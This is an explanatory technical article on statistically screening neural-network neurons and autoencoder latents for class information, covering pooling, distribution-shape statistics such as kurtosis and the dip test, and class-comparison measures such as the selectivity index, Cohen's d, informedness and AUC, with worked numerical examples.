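# Statistical screening of neurons for class information before manual inspection

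## What is being screened and why

Statistical screening of neurons is a method in interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network that classifies images or processes text contains thousands to millions of small computing elements called neurons. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers usually look through the inputs that activate it, which is too slow to do for a whole network. Screening shortens this work. Researchers compute the same statistic for every neuron, rank the neurons by it and inspect the few at the top. In many studies the inputs have class labels, such as "cat" and "lorry" for photographs, and the statistic measures how much a neuron's activity differs between one class and the rest.

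Neuroscientists worked this way first. They recorded from single cells and used indices to summarise how much more strongly a cell responded to some stimuli than to others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, based their selectivity index on those indices. It compares an element's mean activation on its strongest class with its mean activation on all other classes.

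### From activation to one number per input

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. In this example, the fixed function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same toy layer has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is zero. The weights stay the same after training, so the activation depends only on the input.

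In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each filter slides over the image and produces a value at each position, so its output is a map. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for the whole filter, while others call the map a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position within it. Morcos and colleagues use "unit" for both a single neuron and a whole feature map. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a broader definition that includes any function that turns an input into one number.

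Researchers usually get that one number from a map by averaging it. For a map *y* of width *w* and height *h*, the pooled activation is the sum of all its values divided by *w* × *h*. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, pool this way, as do Morcos and colleagues. The alternative is to keep only the largest value. If one position in a 7 × 7 map holds 9.8 and the other 48 hold zero, the average is 0.2 and the maximum is 9.8. If all 49 positions hold 0.2, the average and the maximum are both 0.2. Averaging can therefore give the same value to a unit that responds strongly to one small object and a unit that responds weakly across the whole image. *DCENWCNet* (2025), which describes a classifier for white blood cells, gives a similar reason for taking maxima inside the network itself, which is that averaging smooths the map and can suppress strong local responses. However, the maximum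 depends on a single position, so one outlier can determine it.

Some layers need no pooling because they already supply one number per unit. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses these values directly for the vision transformer layers it studies.

Text raises the same problem, because a language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and each unit has a separate activation at every token. One solution is to use the activation at a single token. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses the special token that represents the whole text in BERT, an older language model. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use the last token, where the model has already processed the rest of the text. The other solution is to pool activations across tokens. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023),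 in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, take the mean or maximum over the stretch of text that has the property of interest. They point out that after pooling, a unit that fires only on French nouns and one that fires only on French verbs can both look like units for French.

### The activation matrix and its labels

With one number per unit and input, the activations fit in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Every screen works on this table, called the activation matrix. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) used small patches of farm photographs to build a separate matrix for each combination of dataset, patch location, network and layer.

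Class labels add another column to the matrix. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that fires only on pets has the column 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The label "pet" gives the same column, while "dog" gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. A class comparison measures how well the unit's column agrees with the label's. Labels can apply to whole inputs, tokens or pixels, and the rows of the matrix have to match. When a dataset has many classes, Gurnee and colleagues give each class its own yes-or-no column, so that one language or part of speech is compared with all the others.

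The inputs outside the class matter as much as the inputs inside it. Suppose a researcher is looking for a unit that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only names of people, some of them politicians, a unit that fires on anything political will separate the two groups just as well. If it contains politicians' names and random words, a unit that fires on people in general will also separate them. Gurnee and colleagues use this case to show that a comparison can distinguish a property only from the alternatives in the dataset.

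Screening is necessary because the table is so large. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined AlexNet, an image classifier with two hidden layers of 4,096 units each. At five minutes per unit, inspecting one of these layers takes 4,096 × 5 = 20,480 minutes, or about 341 hours, which is eight and a half weeks of full-time work on one layer of a small, old network. Gale and colleagues computed their measures by machine and still had time to cover only about 60% of the units in the two layers. Dalal and colleagues started from layers of 256 to 2,048 channels and kept 50 from each for explanation. At five minutes each, 50 channels take a little over four hours.

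### Three questions for a screen

A researcher may first want to know whether a unit's activations have an unusual distribution, which can be checked from the matrix without labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) divides the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by their median. A high ratio means that the unit is nearly inactive on a typical input and strongly active on about one in a hundred, which suggests that those inputs have something in common.

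Testing whether a neuron's activations differ between classes requires labels. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) studies an audio model and measures, for each class of sound, the share of recordings on which a neuron has a positive activation. A neuron is a candidate for manual inspection if it is active on most recordings of a few classes and on hardly any recordings of the others.

No statistic on the matrix can show whether the difference affects the network's output, because the matrix contains only observed values. To find out, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero or to a reference value.

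These questions are easy to confuse. A unit may have a long tail of high activations because it responds to blurred photographs, which occur in every class. Another may separate two classes cleanly even though the later layers give its value almost no weight.

### Chance, size and the number of inputs

Class comparisons also have to account for chance, because among thousands of units, some will differ between two classes in a given set of inputs by chance alone. Statisticians use four terms to deal with this, which a coin example can illustrate.

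If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, a statistical test can assess whether it is fair. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads or at most 40 with a probability of about 0.057, so the p-value is just above the customary cut-off of 0.05. The effect size is how far the coin departs from fairness, here an estimated 10 percentage points. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If the coin truly lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses give a p-value below 0.05 in only about 46% of experiments, while 1,000 tosses do so almost every time.

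*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that a neuron's activations do not differ between images that match its proposed label and images retrieved for other labels. The test rejects this hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 and the matching images have the higher activations.

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. A coin that lands heads 51,000 times in 100,000 flips has a p-value below one in a billion, but an effect size of only one percentage point. Screens often use datasets of that order (Gale and colleagues used 721,536 images), so a unit's difference between classes can be statistically clear but too small to help tell them apart. With a rare class, a handful of examples may give the test too little power to detect a good unit. Because a screen tests every unit in a layer,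 researchers can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of uninformative units among those selected.

### Units that respond to several things

Many units respond to more than one thing, which makes inspection harder. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes an image unit, number 368, that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it activates for exactly one.

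The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. For example, a layer of four units could represent six features by assigning each feature its own pair of units, since four units form six pairs. Each unit then belongs to three pairs and responds to three features, which may be unrelated. The active pair still identifies the feature for later layers, as long as only one feature occurs at a time. If two features occur together and switch on all four units, the pattern is ambiguous, because three different combinations of pairs would produce it. Representing more features than units causes this interference, but it stays low when the features rarely occur together.

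A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the sharing. Researchers train this second network on the activations of the first. It maps those activations to a much wider hidden layer, where only a few values may be non-zero at once, and then reconstructs them from that layer. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is called a latent. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the hidden layer has 6,144 latents, of which at most 8 are active on any token. Researchers hope that with so many latents, each feature will get its own. This often fails, and the paper warns that a poor latent may still fire on several distinct concepts or show no clear pattern.

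Sparse autoencoder latents go into an activation matrix just as neurons do, and they make manual inspection even less practical. Tillman and Mossing (2025) used an autoencoder with about 512,000 latents in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Inspecting each one for five minutes would take more than 42,000 hours, or over twenty working years.

They also found that the best way to pool depends on what the columns contain. When they trained classifiers to detect harassment in text, taking the maximum over tokens helped with latents but hurt with the model's raw activations. A latent is zero at most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the feature appeared anywhere in the text, while the maximum of a raw coordinate has no such natural interpretation. For the sentiment of film reviews, using the last token worked better even with latents, probably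 because the model combines information about the overall sentiment there. *Latent Terms* (2026), on document search, reports slightly better results from summing a latent's activations than from taking the maximum, and attributes this to repeated weak activations that the maximum discards.

### Why a shortlisted unit still needs inspection

A high score is a reason to inspect a neuron, but it doesn't explain what the neuron does, because neurons that behave quite differently can have the same score. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that a neuron that fires on nearly every member of a class and on much else may be polysemantic, or it may respond to a single property broader than the label.

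The dataset can also mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for latents that separate text by ChatGPT from text by people, and one latent correctly ranked a random pair of texts, one from each class, 82% of the time. Inspection showed that it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers were reading activations at the last token, and in that dataset the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The latent did separate the classes, but a researcher who named it after the label without looking at the texts would have been wrong about what it detects.

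Inspection has to cover more than the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Kopf and colleagues argue that these images show only the extreme tail of the neuron's behaviour. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation, so someone who viewed only its strongest images could easily conclude that it responds to a single subject.

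## Screening by the shape of the activation distribution, without labels

Without class labels, a researcher can still plot a histogram of a unit's activations and look at its shape. The histogram may have one hump, two humps, or a spike near zero with a long tail to the right. Screening methods that don't use labels reduce this shape to one number per unit and select the units with the most unusual numbers for manual inspection. Most of these methods are based on the assumption that a unit worth inspecting is nearly inactive on ordinary inputs and strongly active on a few others.

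### Variance, firing rate, skewness and kurtosis

A unit's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. A unit with zero variance has the same activation for every input and can't separate any classes, so a researcher can safely drop it. Variance is a poor way to rank the remaining units because it depends on scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its variance 100 times larger without changing the network's output. Dalal and colleagues used a variance filter in their study of farm photographs.

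The firing rate is the share of inputs on which the activation is above zero. It doesn't depend on scale, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly the unit fires.

Skewness and kurtosis take the strength of firing into account. For both, the researcher subtracts the mean from each activation and divides by the standard deviation. Skewness is the average cube of the results. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long right tail. Kurtosis is the average fourth power, which gives distant values much more weight. An activation five standard deviations from the mean adds 625 to the sum being averaged, while an activation one standard deviation away adds 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract this 3 and report "excess" kurtosis.

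The bimodality coefficient is the squared skewness plus one, all divided by the kurtosis. It can't exceed 1, and researchers treat high values as a sign that the distribution has two humps. A common cut-off is 5/9 (about 0.56), the coefficient of a uniform distribution.

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on a share *p* of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its kurtosis is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3, so kurtosis rises as variance falls.

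| Distribution | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off, active on 1% of inputs | 0.0099 | 9.85 | 98 | 1 |
| On-off, active on half of inputs | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | any | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | any | 0 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Square of a normal variable with mean zero (one peak, long tail) | any | 2.83 | 15 | 0.60 |

If a dataset has two classes of equal size, a unit that fires on every input of one class and on none of the other separates them perfectly. Its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value, so a kurtosis screen would rank it last. With 100 equal classes, a perfect unit for one of them has a kurtosis of 98 and ranks near the top. A kurtosis screen therefore favors units that fire rarely, and whether that helps depends on how rare the classes are.

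The bimodality coefficient is 1 for both on-off units, so it doesn't have this bias. But it can also be high for a distribution with only one peak. The distribution in the last row of the table is above the cut-off only because it is skewed, and many real units have a peak near zero and a long tail.

### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) proposed a more direct test for multiple peaks in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It uses the cumulative curve, whose height at a value *x* is the share of activations at or below *x*. With *n* inputs, the curve climbs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/*n*. As Skeptric's blog article *Dip Statistic for Multimodality* explains, a histogram with one peak rises and then falls, so its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak (convex) and flatter afterwards (concave). With two separate peaks, the curve gets steeper, then flatter, then steeper again.

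The dip is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data and the closest possible curve with one peak. The standard algorithm finds it as follows:

1. Sort the activations, draw their cumulative curve and take the whole range as the interval that may contain the peak.
2. Within this interval, draw the highest convex curve that never goes above the data and the lowest concave curve that never goes below them. These are like strings pulled tight along the underside and the top of the data's curve.
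3. Among the points where either string touches the data, find the one where the strings are furthest apart. This point and the neighbouring contact point of the other string become the ends of a narrower interval.
4. To the left of the new interval, measure the largest gap between the data and the lower string. To the right, measure the largest gap between the data and the upper string. Keep the largest gap found so far.
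5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the strings are no further apart than the gap already kept. The dip is half that gap, because a curve with one peak can run midway between the string and the data.

To get a p-value, the researcher compares the dip with the dips of random samples of the same size drawn from a uniform distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the hardest one-peaked distribution to tell apart from a distribution with several peaks.

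Two software details matter when running the dip test on thousands of units. Mechler's *HartigansDipTest* (2002) translates the original program into MATLAB and adds a check for perfectly one-peaked data, which sent the original into an endless loop. The manual for the R version, CRAN's *Package {diptest}*, gives the smallest possible dip for *n* inputs as 1/(2*n*). With three inputs or fewer, the dip always has this value, so no test is possible.

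The dip of an on-off unit can be worked out by hand. A one-peaked cumulative curve can jump only at its peak. If the unit is active on half the inputs, the data's curve jumps from 0 to 0.5 at an activation of zero and from 0.5 to 1 at an activation of one. The closest one-peaked curve can match the first jump, but at the second it has to pass through 0.75, halfway up, and so misses the data by 0.25, the largest dip any distribution can have. If the unit is active on 1% of inputs, the second jump is only from 0.99 to 1, and the dip is 0.005. Ranking by dip puts the evenly split unit first, while ranking by kurtosis puts it last.

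Few real units switch on and off so cleanly. If a ReLU unit is zero on 90% of inputs and its positive values become steadily rarer as they get larger, the histogram has a single peak at zero, so its dip statistic will be tiny however long the tail is.

### Kurtosis in trained networks

Neuroscientists used kurtosis to describe single cells before anyone applied it to artificial networks. Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, applied it to VGG, a 19-layer image classifier, to compare the network with recordings of 674 cells in two macaques. They used the 806 pictures from the monkey experiments and then 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. They computed the excess kurtosis of every unit in the last seven layers, counting each position in a convolutional map as a separate unit, so each of the four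 convolutional layers contributed 100,352 units.

In every layer except the last, a few units had a kurtosis ten to a hundred times the median. Typical kurtosis tended to rise through the convolutional layers and was lowest in the output layer, which Dong and Hu took to mean that most output units are only weakly selective. But each output unit was trained to score one of the 1,000 classes, so the layer with the most direct information about class had the lowest typical kurtosis. Screening by kurtosis could therefore miss units that carry class information.

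Kurtosis also grew with the number of images. Dong and Hu drew random subsets of 100 to 50,000 images, ten times for each size. In the convolutional layers the average kurtosis levelled off above 10,000 images, but in the two layers before the output it was still rising fast. Kurtosis can grow with the number of images partly because excess kurtosis can't exceed about *n* − 5 for *n* images, a limit reached when a unit responds to exactly one image. That limit is about 801 for 806 images and about 49,995 for 50,000. A small set may also contain none of the rare images that a unit responds to. Kurtosis values are therefore comparable only when measured on the same inputs.

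Dong and Hu also noted that the fourth power makes kurtosis sensitive to noise. They trusted the Pareto tail index more. This index comes from fitting a curve to only the largest activations, and it measures how slowly activations become rarer as they get larger.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that long tails help to find interpretable units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed used for training. They suspected that a neuron with a counterpart in every copy was more likely to respond to a single thing. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation obtainable with random mixtures of neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference,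 averaged over the four other copies, was above 0.5. In a medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the distribution of each neuron's weighted sums before the activation function. Universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis compared with others in their layer. Their sums were usually negative but occasionally large and positive. The remaining neurons typically had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution. When the researchers inspected universal neurons, they usually found a clear interpretation. Many responded to one word or part of a word, and some responded to a comma in the previous token. For 18 of the 26 letters, there was a neuron that responded to the letter itself.

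This supports kurtosis as a first filter, but the study selected neurons by universality and then measured the shape of their activation distributions, while a screen has to start from the shape. The top tenth of neurons by kurtosis would contain about 9,830 neurons. If it included 90% of the universal neurons, about 1,128 of the 9,830, or 11%, would be universal. This is nine times the rate in the whole network, but the other 89% would not be universal, though some of them could also be interpretable.

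A neuron can also fire rarely for an uninteresting reason. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the neurons with the largest weights responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. If texts are 1,000 tokens long, a neuron that is on for this token and off for all others fires on 0.1% of tokens and has a kurtosis of about 998. It would come near the top of any kurtosis ranking that included beginning-of-text tokens.

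### The percentile ratio and SIEVE

The ratio of the 99th percentile to the median is less sensitive than kurtosis to a single extreme value, but it requires a positive median. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on more than half the inputs has a median of zero, so the ratio is undefined for the kind of unit the screen is meant to find. Averaging over a convolutional map makes a zero median less common, because a channel is seldom zero at every position.

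The ratio can also miss responses to fewer than 1% of inputs. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, and 500 of its 50,000 images lie above the 99th percentile. A unit with an activation of 10 on one class and 1 on everything else therefore has a ratio of 1, as does a unit that responds this way to nine classes (450 images). In practice, units often respond partly to related images as well, which raises the 99th percentile.

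*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses the ratio in the first step of SIEVE, a method applied to the layer just before a classifier's output. A neuron passes if its ratio is above 10. The researchers then take its 20 strongest images and crop each to the region where the neuron responded most. A clustering algorithm groups the crops by visual similarity. The number of groups depends on how compact and well separated they are, so a neuron that responds to two things can have two groups. The researchers then use CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to choose the two best descriptions for each group from a fixed list.

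The researchers then test each description on new images. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, and the activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron above its 99th percentile on the original images. Two of the descriptions for neuron 162 of ResNet-18, an image classifier, were "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", both inferred from the images that activated it most strongly. The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and only 0.26 for the beards, which suggests that the second description is wrong.

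On ResNet-50, a larger classifier, SIEVE reached a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best competing method. But SIEVE discards every description whose activation rate is below the initial mean and then averages the rest. With rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, and dropping the last two raises it to 0.77 without improving any description. Without this step, SIEVE's mean was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect, although the percentile filter still removes some of the harder neurons. In the output layer, where the class names supply the right answers, the two methods scored almost the same. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the descriptions' average similarity to the correct names was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of concepts.

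Removing the percentile filter lowered the mean activation rate from 86.3% to 77.9%. The exact threshold hardly mattered, since any value from 4 to 12 gave a mean between 85.6% and 86.3%. The paper doesn't give the number of neurons that passed at each threshold, so it is hard to tell whether a stricter threshold removed many neurons or almost none.

The check also depends on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. For a classifier of satellite images, the mean activation rate fell to 75.5%, which the researchers attribute to generated pictures that looked quite unlike real aerial views.

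### When each class has a bell curve of its own

All tail-based screens are designed to find units that are inactive most of the time. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes units that behave differently. It studies language models on five labelled datasets, including news articles sorted by topic and short texts sorted by emotion. Its "neurons" are the coordinates of the vector that one layer passes to the next. These coordinates can be positive or negative and have no natural resting value of zero.

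Haider and colleagues found that each neuron's activations within a single class were close to normally distributed. In Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta, the average skewness was within 0.01 of zero on every dataset and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0. Results for GPT-2 were similar. The skewness result is weaker evidence than it looks, because long left tails in some neurons cancel long right tails in others in the average.

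The researchers also counted a neuron as practically normal if its cumulative curve was never more than 0.1 away from that of a normal distribution, and over 90% of neurons passed on every dataset. This test is not very sensitive to long tails. If 1% of the values in a normal distribution move to five standard deviations above the mean, the kurtosis rises to about 5.9, but the largest gap between the curves is only about 0.03. The findings describe the typical neuron well, but a small minority could still have long tails, like the universal neurons in GPT-2.

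Screening by shape works poorly for the typical neuron. Suppose a unit's activations are normal in each of two equal classes, with the same standard deviation, and the class means are two standard deviations apart. A random input from the higher class then has a higher activation than a random input from the lower class 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.92). Yet the combined distribution has one hump, a kurtosis of 2.5 and a bimodality coefficient of 0.4, so neither the dip test nor the coefficient would flag the unit. If the higher class makes up only 1% of the inputs, the AUC is the same, but the kurtosis is 3.1, close to the normal distribution's 3.

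When the classes are four standard deviations apart, they hardly overlap. The kurtosis is 1.7 for classes of equal size and 4.8 when the higher class is 1% of the inputs. A kurtosis screen might flag the unit in the second case, but only because its class is rare.

Real units separate classes this well much more often in some settings than in others. Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between the activations of every pair of classes. In BERT on encyclopaedia articles, the overlap was below 25% in 86% of comparisons. In Llama on emotions, it was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons and above 75% in 42%. The BERT model had been fine-tuned on the task, while the Llama model had not.

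In GPT-2 on news topics, setting half the neurons in a late layer to zero lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points on the target topic and 16 on the other topics. Zeroing those neurons only when their activations were within 2.5 standard deviations of the target topic's mean lowered accuracy by 85 and 6 points, respectively. Much of the information about the topic was therefore in activations near the middle of the distribution, which a screen for extreme values misses.

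### What an unusual shape leaves open

Every statistic in this section depends only on a unit's list of activations, not on which input produced which value. Randomly shuffling the activations among the images would leave the variance, kurtosis, percentile ratio and dip unchanged, but would remove any connection with the content of the images. An unusual shape can therefore show that a unit is dead, rarely fires or has values that fall into two groups, but not that the inputs in the tail, or in either group, have anything in common.

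Extreme activations may even occur mostly on the less informative inputs. In *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi (2024) studied networks that process molecules as atoms joined by bonds. They divided each activation by the median of its layer and compared these ratios before and after training. After training, some activations were more than 1,000 times the median. These occurred mostly on the common single and double bonds and seldom on the rarer triple bonds, which Bini and colleagues consider more informative. The ratio uses the median of a whole layer rather than of one unit, but a researcher who ranked units by it could still favor those that respond most strongly to less informative inputs.

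In *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, Saletta and Ferretti (2021) used a screen without labels, followed by manual inspection. Their network learned to compress and reconstruct numerical descriptions of Java methods, which are short blocks of code. For each neuron, they divided the range of activations into 1,000 intervals, counted how many of 10,000 methods fell into each, and computed the entropy of these counts. Entropy is zero when all the values are in one interval and rises as they spread over many. A large group of neurons had entropy near zero because they almost never fired, and another large group had high entropy. A small group with intermediate entropy was inactive on most methods but active on a few.

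Saletta and Ferretti chose nine low-entropy neurons to inspect and published the methods that most strongly activated two of them. The methods for one neuron had similar names and all came from the same software project. Those for the other came from several projects and their names had little in common, and the researchers could not find a shared property when they read the code.

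## Measures and tests that compare classes

If every input has a class label, a researcher can split a unit's column of the activation matrix into two lists, one for the class of interest and one for all other inputs. Measures such as the AUC describe how much the two lists differ, and tests such as Welch's t-test give a p-value for the difference.

The same made-up unit will illustrate all of these measures and tests. Its activations are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on five images of a class, and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on ten other images. The class images usually activate the unit more strongly, but one leaves it at zero and another ties at 2 with two of the other images.

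### Differences between means

The selectivity index is the difference between the highest class mean and the mean of the other classes, divided by the sum of the two. In the example the means are 4 and 1, so the index is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Morcos and colleagues used it in networks with ReLU layers, where activations can't be negative. The index therefore ranges from 0, when every class has the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit.

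The index doesn't make sense with negative activations. If the class mean is 1 and the other mean is −0.5, the index is 1.5/0.5 = 3. If the means are 1 and −1, the denominator is zero. If they are −1 and −3, the index is −0.5, although the class has the higher mean. Adding a constant to every activation doesn't fix this, because the result depends on the constant. Adding 10 to all 15 values in the example lowers the index from 0.6 to 3/25 = 0.12, while the difference between the means stays the same.

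The index also depends only on means. If the five class activations were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20, their mean would still be 4 and the index still 0.6. But the AUC would be 0.36, because the class image would have the higher activation in only 10 of the 50 possible pairs of one class image and one other image, and the lower activation in 24.

The index also gives low scores to units that carry information about several classes. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, and a unit has an activation of 1 on five of them and 0 on the rest. A single activation rules out half the classes, but the index is only 0.38, because the highest class mean is 1 and the mean of the other nine is 4/9. A unit with a mean of 1 on one class and 4/9 on each of the others has the same index. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would also score low, so they repeated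 their experiments with mutual information. The choice of measure affected the results for batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Networks trained with it had less selective feature maps, but those maps had more mutual information with the class.

Cohen's *d* divides the difference between the two means by the typical spread within the lists. In the example, the squared distances from each list's own mean add up to 40 for the class and 10 for the others. Dividing the total of 50 by 13 (15 inputs minus the two estimated means) gives a pooled variance of 3.85 and a standard deviation of 1.96, so *d* is 3/1.96 = 1.53. *d* can take any value, and its sign shows which list has the higher mean. It doesn't change if all the activations are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. It is zero whenever the means are equal, even if half the class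 activates the unit very strongly and the other half suppresses it.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses a standardised mean difference of this kind to look for emotion-sensitive neurons in a model that processes images and text. The study combines the rankings from this and three other measures, and treats disagreement between them as informative.

### Counts above a threshold

Precision among the top *k* inputs is the share of a unit's *k* most strongly activating images that belong to a given class. It may be useful to a researcher who plans to look at those images. In the example, the three strongest images, with activations of 8, 6 and 4, all belong to the class, so top-3 precision is 1.0. With *k* = 4 it drops to 0.75. The measure ranges from 0 to 1, and an uninformative unit scores about the class's share of the dataset.

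Gale and colleagues scored a unit by the share of its 60 strongest images that belonged to a class, which doesn't measure its response to the rest of the class. Their dataset had 1,241 images of monarch butterflies, so a unit could score 1.0 for this class while responding to fewer than 5% of its images. A class with fewer than 60 images has the opposite problem, because it can't fill all 60 places. For a class of 50 images, the highest possible score is 0.83.

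Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class that activates the unit more strongly than every input outside the class. In the example, the highest activation outside the class is 3, and three of the five class images exceed it, which gives 0.6. A score of 1 means the two lists don't overlap. The measure depends heavily on the highest activation outside the class. If the image with an activation of 3 had one of 9 instead, perhaps because someone had mislabelled it, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0, while the AUC would fall only from 0.80 to 0.74. Gale and colleagues therefore also computed recall at 95% precision, which tolerates a few such images.

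Maximum informedness measures how well the best threshold separates the lists. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus one, where recall is the share of class inputs above the threshold and specificity is the share of other inputs at or below it.

| Images count as active above | Recall | Specificity | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
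| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The maximum informedness is 0.6. An uninformative unit has an informedness of about 0 at any fixed threshold, and a perfect unit reaches 1. Gale and colleagues took the highest value over all classes and thresholds.

Informedness doesn't reflect how rare the class is, because recall is computed only over the class images and specificity only over the other images. Suppose a class has 50 of 50,000 images, and a unit has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives an informedness of 0.85. The unit is above the threshold on 45 class images and about 2,500 others, so someone who looked through these images would find the class in fewer than 2% of them.

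Some units respond to a handful of classes, and an index that names only one of them is misleading. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, proposed a class index for this case:

1. Take the *N* images that activate the unit most, with *N* at most 100.
2. Weight each image by its activation divided by the unit's maximum.
3. Compute each class's share of the total weight.
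4. Count the smallest number of classes, *M*, whose shares together reach a chosen threshold.
5. The index is (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − 1).

The index is 1 if one class is enough and 0 if every image is needed and each comes from a different class. The accompanying list of *M* classes shows whether a unit responds to, say, several breeds of dog. Rafegas and colleagues found highly selective units well before the final layers of an image classifier, including one for digital clocks in the second layer. But the index separates units poorly at the top of the scale. With 100 images, a unit that needs two classes scores 0.99 and one that needs ten scores 0.91, so the list is more useful than the index. Like top-*k* precision, the index also uses only the strongest images.

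### AUC and average precision

The AUC is the fraction of pairs of one class input and one non-class input in which the class input has the higher activation, with ties counted as half. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs. The class image with activation 0 ties with four of the non-class images, which adds 2. The class image at 2 is higher than seven and ties with two, which adds 8. The class images at 4, 6 and 8 are higher than all ten and add 10 each. The total is 40, so the AUC is 40/50 = 0.8.

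An AUC of 1 means that every input in the class has a higher activation than every input outside it, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 is the expected value for an uninformative unit. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it also works when some are negative. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used it to score neurons in protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in a protein, against concepts such as a group of biochemically similar amino acids. They used 1 − AUC for neurons whose activations were mostly negative.

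If both lists follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC equals the share of a standard normal distribution below *d*/√2, where *d* is Cohen's *d*. For *d* = 1.53 this gives 0.86. The example's AUC is lower because its class activations are much more spread out than the other activations.

The AUC misses two-sided responses. If half the class has the highest activations in the dataset and the other half has the lowest, the AUC is 0.5. It also drops very little when the label is narrower than the class the unit responds to. Suppose a unit is on for all 100 pictures of dogs in a set of 10,000 and off for the rest. If the label is "poodle" and 50 of the dogs are poodles, the AUC is 0.997, because the unit is off for 9,900 of the 9,950 pictures without poodles.

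Average precision shows the problem with a score of 0.5, because half of the active images aren't poodles. To compute it, a researcher lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the products. In the example, the images at 8, 6 and 4 each add 0.2 to recall at a precision of 1. The image at 2 adds 0.2 at a precision of 4/7, and the image at 0 adds 0.2 at a precision of 5/15. The sum is 0.78.

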